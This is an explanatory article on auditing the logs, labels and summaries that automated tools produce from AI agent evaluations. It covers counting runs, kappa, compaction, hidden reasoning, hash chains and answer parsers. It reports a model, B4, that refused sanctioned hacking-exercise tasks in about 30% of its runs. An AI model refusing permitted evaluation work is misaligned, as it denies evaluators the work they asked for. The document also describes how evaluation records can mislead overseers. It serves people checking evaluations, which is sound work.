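# Checking the records of AI model evaluations that automated tools produce or summarise

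## Evaluation records and how their accuracy is measured

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester sets. Many current evaluations test agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so that they can work on a task over many steps. The scores influence decisions about whether to release, fund or deploy a model.

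Each attempt at a task is called a run, and the evaluation software records it in a log. Few people read logs in full. Programs and language models turn them into labels, counts and short summaries, and the published result is based on those. Checking evaluation records means comparing the labels, counts and summaries with what happened in the run. Errors can raise or lower a score. For example, a model may get credit for an answer it copied, or be marked as failing a task that a software fault made impossible.

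### From a run to a published percentage

In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a case study titled *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Researchers gave nine models 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises where the solver must find a hidden string, the flag. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs.

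At the start of each run, the software sent the model labelled B4 in the paper a system message describing its role and a user message with the task. B4 replied with a message that could contain private reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call. The software ran the tool and returned the output, and B4 replied again. The run ended when the agent submitted the right flag, exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In about 30% of its runs, B4 never engaged with the task. These runs lasted about 800 messages, and 95% of what B4 wrote in them was a variant of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", typically sent through the tool for submitting flags.

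Even the log, the fullest record of such a run, is incomplete. According to *Log Files*, UK AISI's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, a log contains the task, the model and its settings, token counts, errors, and for every run the input, the output, the target answer and the score. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. For all other calls, a reviewer has only Inspect's rendering of the exchange and cannot check it against the raw data.

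A transcript is the part of the log that shows, in order, what the model received, what it wrote and what its tools returned. It leaves out settings, token counts and timings. A tool that prepares the transcript for a language model to read can remove more. Meridian Labs and UK AISI build Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. Its function for preparing them removes system messages by default, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Scout*. Anyone reading the resulting text would see B4's refusals without the system message that set out its role.

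The label reduces a transcript to one word. B4's run is labelled "fail", and so is a run in which another model tried everything and came close. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that a single pass-or-fail bit discards the actions, tool calls and reasoning behind the outcome. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, because graders make mistakes too. A further label such as "refused" restores some of the information that pass-or-fail discards. UK AISI assigned such labels with keyword searches and with a scanner, a language model instructed to read text and label it. The scanner was given one piece of commentary at a time, without tool calls or reasoning, and covered only some of the runs. UK AISI treated the scanner's results as accurate but said it would have preferred to validate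 them.

When a summary compresses many labels and transcripts into a few sentences, numbers can end up attached to the wrong thing. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter post on the same study, reports that one agent refused in 10% of its attempts while another set off the provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. In the full case study, a stock refusal sentence appears in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and the policy flag appears in 31% of B5's. Both figures in the shorter post therefore seem to describe B5, with B4, which refused most, left out.

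UK AISI's headline figure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, which was 55% for the newest model from each developer. A task solved once counts the same as one solved ten times. For B4, the figure also does not separate tasks the model could not solve from tasks it never tried, and the authors concluded that they could not comment on whether it could solve the untried tasks.

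### Four questions a check can ask

Each step in this chain can fail on its own, so a reviewer needs to know which step a given check covers.

1. Is the log complete? A run can break off, or a file can lose its end. A fix listed by UK AISI (2026) in autumn 2026 concerned truncated Inspect logs that read as empty; the software now raises an error when it meets one. No care in labelling makes up for runs that are missing from the file.

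2. Does the label fit the transcript? Somebody has to read the transcript and judge. The label may also answer a question that hardly arose in the run. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, examined up to 1,000 transcripts from each of eight models and found that several models re-checked a calculator's results on arithmetic, while none re-checked the same calculator on chemistry. "Did not verify" is a remark about the model in one setting and perhaps about the task in the other.

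3. Does the summary match the transcripts? This check needs the transcripts themselves. *Transect* (2026) describes an analysis tool that can still produce its report from stored results after the source transcripts have gone, but the excerpts will be absent, and with them a reader's means of comparison.

4. Does the total follow from the labels? Suppose 100 runs give 60 passes, 30 failures and 10 results with no value. The pass rate is 60% if those ten count and 67% if they drop out. Scout, when used for scoring, once dropped results without a value altogether. After a change described by Meridian Labs (2026), it records them as "no answer" if they carry an explanation or other detail.

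B4's pass rate could be accurate on all four counts. Its log may be complete, "fail" is the right label under the task's rules, and the total follows from the labels. But the evaluation had no label for refusal until someone read the transcripts and saw that it needed one.

### Why people read so little of it

Most of UK AISI's transcripts ran to between 100 and 800 messages, and many contained more than 10,000 words. If all 6,390 had been 10,000 words long, they would total about 64 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,300 hours, more than two working years, to read the transcripts from one experiment on one kind of task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a leaderboard that produced 21,730 agent runs and 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. By May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were describing agents that may take thousands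 of actions and use millions of tokens on a single task.

Evaluators use software to read the transcripts, which raises the objection that if a model's behaviour needs checking, so does the model that reads the transcripts, and the one that checks the reader, without end. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader. This is plausible as a general argument about difficulty, but people still have to measure whether a particular tool reads well enough to apply a particular label.

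The practice grew out of spot reading, and UK AISI's case study still began with people reading a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. For years most of the know-how was in blog posts and internal reports, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 the research organisation Transluce released Docent, which uses language models to search transcripts for corrupted tasks, faults in the software around the agent and unexpected behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to four of their nine benchmarks later that year. At a workshop in July 2025, UK AISI researcher Ududec complained in *Beyond Pass/Fail* that evaluation reports covered what agents accomplish but gave no detail on how. Inspect Scout came out of UK AISI's work with Meridian Labs, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) advised on its features,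 according to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. UK AISI and CAISI worked with other evaluators to write *Seven Simple Steps*, which runs from defining a purpose to building, validating and using a scanner. The newer tools work on whole collections of runs. Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes reports that cite every run behind each claim. Transect, which UK AISI introduced in October 2026, computes descriptive summaries and leaves judgements of an agent's performance to a human reviewer.

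### Measuring how often a tool is right

Suppose a tool screens 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which are faulty, for example because a missing program made the task impossible. The prevalence, or share of transcripts that are faulty, is 5%. The tool's sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty transcripts that it flags, here 0.8. Its specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it doesn't flag, here 0.9. Every number in the table follows from these values.

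| | Faulty | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 40 faulty transcripts, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are faulty, is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Most of its flags are false alarms even though it is right about nine clean transcripts in ten, because clean transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1.

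Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that the tool gets right, here 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A tool that flags nothing would score 95%, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would pick the one that never finds a fault.

A precision of 30% may be excellent for a reviewer hunting faults, who can find 40 of the 50 faulty transcripts by reading 135 instead of 1,000. It is poor for a published rate, because reporting that 13.5% of transcripts were faulty overstates the true rate of 5% nearly threefold. Kirgis and colleagues similarly make the choice of measure depend on purpose. An analyst looking for rare disasters, such as an agent deleting a database, can check every alarm by hand and should worry about misses. An analyst estimating how some behaviour affects success has to control both false alarms and misses.

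Precision also depends on the prevalence of faults. If the same tool checks 1,000 transcripts, 500 of them faulty, it flags 400 of the faulty ones and 50 clean ones, so its precision is 89%. Precision measured on a test set to which someone has added many faulty transcripts will overstate the tool's precision where faults are rare.

Kappa deals with another weakness of plain agreement. Two labellers who both call nearly everything clean will agree most of the time without either of them looking. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

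kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the tool flags 13.5% of transcripts and 5% are truly faulty. By chance, the tool's verdict and the true label would both be "faulty" for 0.7% of transcripts (0.135 × 0.05) and both "clean" for 82.2% (0.865 × 0.95), a total of 82.9%. The actual agreement is 89.5%, so kappa is (0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The tool that flags nothing gets 0, so kappa correctly ranks it below the tool in the example.

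Published audits show how much agreement and kappa can differ. For *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long data-analysis tasks, people reviewed 450 automated judgements without seeing the automated judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 419, or 93%. Half of the audited labels were "correct" and half "incorrect", so chance agreement was 50% and kappa works out at 0.86. Agreement was only a few points higher than the imaginary tool's, but kappa was more than twice as high. Adeniji and colleagues report a much lower kappa, 0.29, for labels recording whether a model verified its work, the least reliable labels in their human review.

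Kappa does not show whether a judge's errors raise or lower the score. In the *LongDS-Bench* audit, the automated judge passed 22 answers that people called wrong and failed 9 that people called right, so its errors raised the score on balance. Where labels are counts or points on a scale, a weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, compared two automated judges on how many unnecessary questions an agent had asked. The judges gave the same count in 98.6% of cases, with a kappa of 0.90 and a weighted kappa of 0.87. The lower weighted kappa suggests that their few disagreements tended to be large.

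All of these measures treat one set of labels, usually from people, as the reference, and those labels can be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026), which reviews the work of coding agents, calls human labelling of long transcripts exhausting and error-prone. It also reports an impression, from informal trials without published figures, that a language model agreed with the human labellers at least as well as they agreed with one another. In *iPrefBench*, a human check of 100 runs found 95.7% agreement on individual criteria, with a kappa of 0.89. But only one person labelled each case in that check and in the *LongDS-Bench* audit, so neither shows how often a second person would have differed.

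When true cases are rare, even a small error rate in the reference can greatly distort a tool's measured accuracy. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, the human reviewer might catch all 50 faults but also mark 2% of the clean transcripts, 19 of them, as faulty. If these errors are unrelated to the tool's own, the tool will have flagged about two of the 19. It will then appear to have found 42 of 69 faults, so its measured sensitivity will be 61% rather than the true 80%.

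## Checking that the log is a complete record of the run

A reviewer should count the runs before checking any labels, because accurate labels cannot make up for missing runs. The reviewer should then replay recorded tool calls, repeat some runs, and confirm that the log stores settings and versions. Even a log that passes all these checks can lack things the model saw or wrote.

### A study with known tool errors

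Most evaluations have no independent record of what a tool should have returned, but one built by Adeniji and colleagues has. Eight models used a calculator to solve arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a public dataset. On each call, the software had a 0.15 probability of replacing the calculator's result with a wrong one. It changed whole numbers by one or two or swapped two neighbouring digits, and it changed other numbers by 5%. The prompt told the models to use the calculator but not that it could be wrong. For every call, the log stores the input, the true result, the result returned and a flag showing whether the software replaced the result. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6.

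Each model attempted 500 problems under two sets of random faults, for a total of 1,000 runs. A second task used chemistry questions that depend on stored molecular energies, which a model cannot calculate without a tool. This task added two tools, one that searches for molecules and one that retrieves their properties, both with the same fault rate as the calculator. Five models attempted 280 chemistry questions three times, twice with faults and once without.

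### Counting the runs

The number of planned runs is the number of tasks times the number of attempts times the number of models. Each planned run should end up in exactly one group:

planned = completed + censored + failed + excluded

A censored run hit a limit or ended without an answer, so its outcome is unknown. A failed run stopped because of a software or server fault, and an excluded run is one somebody removed afterwards. If the right-hand side is too small, runs are missing. If it is too large, some runs were counted twice, which can happen after a restart because Inspect writes a retried evaluation to a new file and keeps the old one. In the faulty-tool study, 948 questions ran twice. The study kept the completed run if the other had broken off, and the earlier run otherwise, without considering which answer was right.

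The groups also need consistent definitions. The study's results table lists 79 censored runs for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, under a heading that covers both step-limit stops and missing answers. But the text reports 79 step-limit stops and another 49 runs that stopped without an answer. Nemotron got 831 of 1,000 runs right, or 83.1%. Its score is 95.3% over the 872 runs that gave an answer, but a reader who subtracted only the table's 79 runs would get 90.2%.

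In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues checked that every pairing of model and evaluation had the same number of runs, and filtered out empty and incomplete runs. Their final database held 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number is not divisible by four, so some models contributed more transcripts than others. A reader would need to know how many runs were filtered out to find out why.

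The first thing to check is the status Inspect gives each log. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a log whose process died stays marked "started" and lacks any finished runs that Inspect had not yet written to the file. Inspect keeps those runs in a separate database for three days, so an evaluator has to recover them within that time. A log marked "success" can still contain runs that hit errors or never finished, because an evaluator can tell Inspect to tolerate any number of errors, or to close a crashed log by marking its hanging runs as terminated. A reviewer therefore has to count errors run by run. By default, Inspect also treats a response blocked by the provider's content filter as an ordinary event and scores whatever the agent had produced, so blocked runs can go unnoticed among the failures.

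### When excluding failed runs biases the result

Runs without an outcome can change a score substantially. The table shows three cases from the faulty-tool study. The last column and Mistral's 57% are calculated from the published figures.

| Model and task | Runs without an outcome | Correct, all runs | Correct, runs with an outcome | Correct if every missing run had succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
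| Nemotron, arithmetic | 128 of 1,000 | 83.1% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| Gpt-oss-20b, chemistry without faults | about 47% of 280 | 52% | 97% | 99% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 340 of 1,000 | 57% | 87.0% | 91% |

Anyone who drops the missing runs is assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which is doubtful for Nemotron. Some of its runs looped, calling the calculator more than a hundred times. In a smaller test on 30 problems under three sets of faults, raising the limit from 50 to 150 steps only reduced the unfinished runs from 13 to 9 out of 90. Running out of steps seems to be one of the ways Nemotron fails, and leaving those runs out hides it. Adeniji and colleagues count them as incorrect and report their number, which is right if the aim is to measure how often the model finishes correctly within the limit.

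Gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has released, presents the opposite problem. When one of its messages contained several lookup requests, the server sometimes failed to parse them and returned them as plain text. This ended 359 of its chemistry runs, with and without faults, and it makes little sense to count these as the model's failures. But runs on questions that need several lookups were presumably more likely to end this way, so the surviving runs may be easier than average. The effect is probably small, since the other four models scored between 93% and 100% on the same questions. Still, the 97% is based on about half of the questions and should appear with that coverage beside it.

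Server errors ended 34% of Mistral-Large-3's arithmetic runs. The software required a tool call in the first message, and in 322 of the 340 errors the model had replied in prose instead. Adeniji and colleagues classify this as a conflict between the evaluation software and the server. One could object that the prompt told the model to use the calculator, and that under the same rules a run that stops without an answer counts against the model.

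The exclusion does little harm to the study's comparison of accuracy when the first calculator result was wrong with accuracy when it was right. Of the 340 errors, 319 came before any tool had returned anything, so they cannot have depended on the faults. The effect on Mistral's overall accuracy is unknown, because the problems it answered in prose could have been easier or harder than the others.

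Excluding a run is safe when the cause has nothing to do with how the run would have ended, as with a power cut, but risky when the cause is something the model did. Sorting runs by what happened during them carries the same risk. Nemotron's accuracy differs by about 26 points between runs that contained a fault and runs that did not, but runs that are going badly make more calls and so tend to have more faults. Sorting only by whether the first call was faulty, which was decided by chance before the run could go wrong, gives a gap of 8.4 points.

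Automatic retries can introduce a similar bias. Suppose an agent solves a kind of task 40% of the time, answers wrongly 40% of the time and crashes the other 20%. If crashes count as failures, it scores 40%. With one retry after each crash, it scores 48% (0.40 + 0.20 × 0.40), because only crashed runs get a second attempt. UK AISI warns of this effect and advises comparing retried runs with the rest. Inspect makes this comparison possible by keeping the original errors in the log.

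UK AISI's *inspect log* also describes two Inspect commands for handling a bad run after the evaluation has finished. One removes the run from the average, and the other gives it the score that a solver which does nothing would get on the same task. Both keep the earlier score and record who made the change and why. An evaluator should choose between them before seeing which gives the better result, and should publish both rates if they differ much.

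### Replaying tool calls

To replay a run, a reviewer feeds the recorded inputs back into the tools and compares the outputs with those in the log. The faulty-tool study made this possible by deriving each question's faults from a fixed starting number, or seed, so a question always receives the same sequence of faults, whatever order the questions run in.

Adeniji and colleagues replayed every recorded tool call in 10,881 runs, and all of them matched. That is more runs than the arithmetic task had, so the count must include chemistry runs. The two tasks together had 12,200 planned runs, and the remaining 1,300 or so probably contained no tool calls to replay.

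The match shows that the tools and the fault mechanism behaved as described. It should also reveal if the log is missing a call from the middle of a run, because the later calls would no longer line up with the sequence of faults, but it would not reveal a call missing from the end.

Replaying the calls works because a calculator gives the same output every time and the chemistry data never change. The log stores a fingerprint of the data, and the replay program rejects runs made with a different version. If an agent browsed live websites, nobody can replay its calls this way unless the evaluator saved copies of the pages.

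### Repeating runs

Repeating a whole run instead tests whether the result is stable. Evaluators often set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to 0 in the hope of getting the same answer each time. When questions were run twice under identical conditions at temperature 0, Mistral's two runs agreed on correctness for 511 of 516 questions. The two gpt-oss-20b runs agreed for only 398 of 432, and its answers to the other 8% changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

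An auditor who re-ran 100 of those gpt-oss-20b questions should therefore expect about eight different outcomes even if the log were perfect. A mismatch on one question is weak evidence of an error in the record, but it does mean that a label from one run doesn't establish how the model will handle that question every time.

The variation can also be mistaken for a finding. In the test of step and token limits, Nemotron solved 21 of 30 problems in the first run with the standard limits and 27 in each of two later runs with different faults. If the authors had stopped after the first run, the standard limits would have looked harmful. They note that a different group of servers handled the later runs, which may have contributed to the change.

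### Confirming settings and versions

A reviewer can repeat a run only if its settings were recorded. One command extracts the task, model, generation settings and agent configuration from an Inspect log into a file for rerunning the evaluation. But the log records the settings that the evaluator requested, and the provider may not have applied them.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the reasoning feature of its Claude models, describes a case where the provider turns reasoning off for a request without reporting an error. This happens when software switches reasoning on or off partway through a series of tool calls. The setting alone would then mislead a reviewer. Anthropic advises checking whether the response contains any reasoning blocks.

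Other differences arise in how the evaluation software communicates with the model. In the faulty-tool study, the service supplying Claude Sonnet 5 stopped accepting a temperature setting, so its main arithmetic runs used the provider's default while every other model's used 0. Llama-3.1 could not accept an earlier message containing several tool calls, so the software split such messages for that model only. The authors report both differences. A reader with only the shared configuration file would have assumed that all the models were treated identically.

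For most current providers, Inspect also stores the identifier of each request, except when it sends requests in batches. An evaluator who doubts an entry can use the identifier to ask the provider about that call. Inspect can keep the raw text of every call too, but this requires a separate option and a lot of storage.

### What a log can lack when nothing failed

Even when a run finishes normally and every setting is on file, the log can omit some of the model's input or include material the model never received.

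Agent software often shortens long tool results before passing them on. Docker's documentation for its agent tool describes settings that trim oversized results such as a full build log or a large file dump. If the software shortens a result before the model reads it, a transcript containing the short version accurately records what the model saw, but the reviewer cannot tell whether the missing part held the answer. If the software shortens only the stored copy, the reviewer cannot see everything the model saw.

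Inspect's option for leaving images out of logs works in the second way, since the model still receives images from the task input. In a third case, the text is in the file but a scanner misses it, because Inspect moves large pieces of content into attachments to save space and the scanner reads the events without loading the attachments. Dubois and colleagues list truncated tool output among the signs of a faulty environment that reviewers should search for.

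**Replaced context.** Agent software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the run can continue within the context window. Developers call this compaction. UK AISI's *Compaction* describes several methods, which by default start when the input reaches 90% of the window. In one, a model (by default the one under test) writes a summary that replaces the conversation so far. Another deletes all but the latest three tool results. A third drops the oldest messages and keeps 80% of the conversation.

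Inspect applies these changes only to what the model receives, and the agent keeps the full history. A reviewer reading that history may see a password at message 40 and conclude that the model ignored it at message 400, when the software had already removed it from the model's input. The reviewer can avoid this mistake by checking the messages sent with the call that produced message 400, which Inspect stores as a separate event.

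In Pydantic's agent framework, compaction replaces the run's message history with a condensed version, while a separate object keeps the whole conversation, according to Pydantic's *Compaction*. An evaluator who saves only the message history loses the original messages. According to a proposal by the developer benbrandt for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other programs, the protocol has no way to report that compaction took place or to mark the point in the session history. A reader of such a history could not tell where the model began working from a condensed version.

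Summaries written during a run also affect the rest of the run. OpenAI's guidance for developers warns that they can drop details or give them the wrong weight, and that a false statement in a summary can mislead the agent from then on. It recommends logging each summary with the prompt that produced it. The summary can't always be logged in readable form, because when OpenAI's servers do the condensing, they return an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret. Inspect's recommended setting uses the provider's method where one exists, so an evaluator can end up with an unreadable step without having chosen it.

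Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, but their providers withhold most of it. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of its models. A developer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so the billed token count will exceed the text in the log, and the gap gives some idea of how much is missing.

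Asking the model to explain its reasoning in its answer is a poor substitute. Anthropic may refuse such a request on several of these models, and a careless reviewer could then mistake that refusal for the model declining the task.

OpenAI has a similar policy. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older models o3 and o4-mini, states that users see only a summary of the reasoning. The summary could also be missing. A reply in the developer-forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* said this was expected under some conditions, particularly when the request included tools, as nearly every agent evaluation does.

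Models that evaluators run on their own machines are easier to inspect. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can handle the full reasoning of its open-weight models, and tells them to remove earlier reasoning from the conversation once the model has given a final answer. A complete log of these models, too, can therefore contain reasoning that was no longer in the model's context at a later turn.

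Some labels are less certain when the log lacks the model's reasoning. A model that replaces a wrong calculator result without comment may have noted the error in its hidden reasoning, which only the provider can read. Adeniji and colleagues therefore treat their counts of silent corrections as upper bounds for models that do not return their reasoning.

A reviewer may want to restart a recorded run from the middle to see whether the model makes the same choice again, but restrictions on reusing the model's reasoning can limit this. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, several recent models return an error if anything before a reasoning block has changed, although on some of them this applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On four models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it again. If an outside reviewer sends the transcript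 from another account, the provider drops the reasoning and the model continues without it. Anthropic introduced the rules to stop others from extracting reasoning to train rival models, but they also prevent an independent reviewer from continuing the run under the original conditions.

### Detecting later edits

A log that was complete on the day of the run can change afterwards, sometimes for good reasons. Inspect has a function for correcting scores that keeps the old value and records who made the change and why, but its use is optional. A person with access to the file can alter a score directly and leave no entry in the edit history. UK AISI itself cautions that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it.

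Chained hashes make such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and changing a single character of the data gives a different string. In a chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

If someone later changes entry 1, hash 1 no longer matches it, and recomputing hash 1 changes every later hash. Deleting or inserting an entry has the same effect. The final hash therefore depends on every entry in the log.

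A hash chain protects the log only if a copy of the final hash is kept where someone editing the log cannot change it, for example with an outside auditor or in a public register. Otherwise that person can change an entry, recompute the whole chain and present a consistent log. The copy also has to be deposited soon after the run, because the chain does not protect against changes made before the deposit.

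Even a properly deposited chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Suppose the calculator returns 5 and a bug makes the software log 6. The hash covers the 6, so every later check will confirm that the entry has not changed. Replaying the call could reveal the mistake, because replay compares the entry with what the tool returns.

A chain also does not reveal a run that never entered the log. An evaluator could run a model twenty times, log only the ten best runs and produce a flawless chain for those ten. To guard against this, the evaluator can deposit a list of planned runs before the first one starts, for a reviewer to compare with the finished log. If the provider agrees to share its records of requests, the reviewer also has a second count that the evaluator does not control.

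## Checking labels assigned by fixed rules

Once the log is complete, the reviewer can check whether the labels match the transcripts. The simplest labelling tools are detectors, programs that apply fixed rules. A detector takes little compute and gives the same text the same label every time, so a reviewer can trace any label back to the rule behind it. But a rule that mishandles one way of writing an answer will mishandle it in every run where it occurs.

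### How a rule produces a label

An answer parser finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with the correct one. In the faulty-tool study, Adeniji and colleagues used a parser that took the number after the last "FINAL ANSWER:". Arithmetic answers had to match exactly, and chemistry answers had to match within a small tolerance.

Other parsers try several patterns in order. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) prints one for multiple-choice questions. The parser's first pattern looks for a letter after the word "answer", and its third looks for a letter after "the answer is". Applied as printed to "The answer is C", the first pattern captures the "i" of "is", so the parser never reaches the third. Later code may reject letters that are not among the options, and the study gives priority to a language model's reading of the answer where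 there is one. Still, a reviewer can find this kind of fault by trying the rule on a few ordinary sentences.

A phrase matcher searches the text for stock expressions. The one in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) labels a response a refusal if it contains any listed phrase, such as "I'm unable to".

A behaviour detector compares different steps of a run. Adeniji and colleagues' verification detector records a check when the model sends the calculator an expression it sent in an earlier step. Their impact detector follows each wrong tool result through the next 30 steps. It labels the result "used" if the wrong value reaches the final answer or appears without the true value, "replaced" if the true value appears instead, and "inconclusive" if neither appears.

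### Correct answers that a parser rejects

Llama-3.1 left out the answer line in 25 of its 840 chemistry runs. In 17 of those 25, it gave the correct value in prose, but the parser scored all 25 as unanswered, which lowered the model's score by about two percentage points. On arithmetic, the parser needed an extra rule to accept "192 million" as a number.

Number formats cause similar losses. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a parser for multilingual maths problems that treats the full stop as the decimal sign. French and German use a comma, so a model can lose marks for correct arithmetic in those languages.

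Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On mathematics, their precision is at least 0.99, but their average sensitivity is 0.86 to 0.93. On general science questions, average sensitivity falls to 0.35 to 0.58. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule rejected 52 correct answers in a set of 500 and accepted no wrong ones. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the stored answer was the equivalent fraction 448/15625.

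Such errors can change rankings because models format their answers differently, so some models are affected more than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a parser failed on 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to a set of science questions, and on 0.0% of those from the next larger model in the family. According to the technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern-based scoring placed Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on a test of general knowledge, while human scoring reversed their order.

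The damage is often small, however. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Changing the rule for extracting answers moved one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that improving the extraction of Korean answers barely changed the model rankings, with a correlation of 0.99 between old and new. An evaluator can check how much a score depends on the parser by running a second parser over the stored outputs. The outputs stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the parser.

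Answers that the parser cannot read raise the same problem as runs without an outcome. Berriche and colleagues found a gap of 99.8 points between counting these answers and leaving them out. A gap that large would arise if only two answers in 1,000 were readable and both were right. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) is a milder case. It leaves unreadable responses out of its accuracy figures, but reports that 22% of the parsing failures were outputs such as endless repetitions of a character, which a user would consider a failure of the model.

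### Refusals that a phrase list misses or invents

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 refusal phrases against the labels two people agreed on for 200 model responses. The list caught 53 of the 94 refusals and wrongly flagged four other responses. Most of the refusals it missed used indirect wording. An evaluator relying on the list would have reported a refusal rate of 28.5%, compared with 47% from the human labels.

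The matcher in *Defensive Refusal Bias* made the opposite error and labelled half of another 200 responses as refusals, more than the human reviewers did. Agreement with people was still similar in the two studies, at 77.5% and 80%.

Some evaluators check only the responses that the matcher flagged as refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a hand check confirmed 63 of 67 flags. The other four responses were substantive answers with the matched phrase in the middle. Two of the four were the only flags for Gemma 3 and Mistral, so without the check both models would have appeared to refuse occasionally. But reading only flagged responses can't reveal refusals that the rule missed, which were the main problem in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*.

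### A correction recorded as no check

A behaviour detector can follow its rule and still give a misleading picture of the run. When a calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, Claude Opus 4.8 continued with 6 without calling the calculator again or mentioning the discrepancy, and its final answer was right. The impact detector recorded that the model had replaced the wrong value, but the verification detector recorded no check because it counts only repeated calls.

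Adeniji and colleagues call this a silent override. Of the faults that the impact detector could classify, Claude Opus 4.8 silently replaced 57% and Mistral-Large-3 85%. The researchers note that these shares are approximate because replacements were classed as silent using a list of phrases.

The verification label therefore groups models that behave very differently. Mistral used the wrong value in 10% of the decidable cases, and Llama-3.1 in 63%. A table of verification rates would show both as models that trust the calculator blindly, because Mistral repeated a calculation in only 6 of its 660 completed arithmetic runs and Llama-3.1 never did.

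Nemotron-3-Ultra had the highest verification count, with repeated calculations in 278 of 1,000 runs. It was also the model that tended to get stuck in loops, which repeat calls without checking anything.

### Kappa for the verification detector

One of the study's authors reviewed 90 transcripts from a pilot with 30 problems and six models. For 81 of them, the human and automatic verification labels were comparable. The published counts give this table:

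| | Reviewer: checked | Reviewer: did not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: checked | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Detector: did not check | 2 | 63 | 65 |
| Total | 6 | 75 | 81 |

The two agree on 4 + 63 = 67 transcripts, or 82.7%. Chance agreement and kappa follow as in the earlier example:

chance agreement = (16/81 × 6/81) + (65/81 × 75/81) = 0.015 + 0.743 = 0.758

kappa = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.29

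The detector's precision is 4 out of 16, or 25%. It found a check in 20% of the transcripts, while the reviewer found one in 7%, so the detector overstated the verification rate by a factor of nearly three on this set. A program that always answered "did not check" would have agreed with the reviewer on 75 of the 81 transcripts, or 93%.

All 12 false detections occurred because the rule treats any repeated call as a check. In the two missed cases, the model wrote that a tool result was wrong and explained why, but did not recalculate. Ten of the 14 disagreements come from Nemotron's 17 reviewed transcripts, so its count of 278 runs with checks deserves little trust.

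The kappa is uncertain. The reviewer chose the transcripts partly by what the detectors had flagged, which probably brought in more difficult cases than a random sample would have. But the reviewer could see the automatic labels during the review, and confirmed all of them in one step for 67 of the 90 transcripts, which makes agreement more likely.

### Undecidable cases and revised detectors

Sometimes the transcript lacks the information a detector needs to choose a label. If the calculator returns a wrong value and neither that value nor the true one appears again, nobody can tell from the text whether the error spread. The impact detector labels such cases "inconclusive". Some detectors have no such label. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) describes one that searches a model's written reasoning for an open mention of what influenced its answer. If no pattern matches,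 the detector labels the reasoning "unfaithful", even when the patterns have missed a mention.

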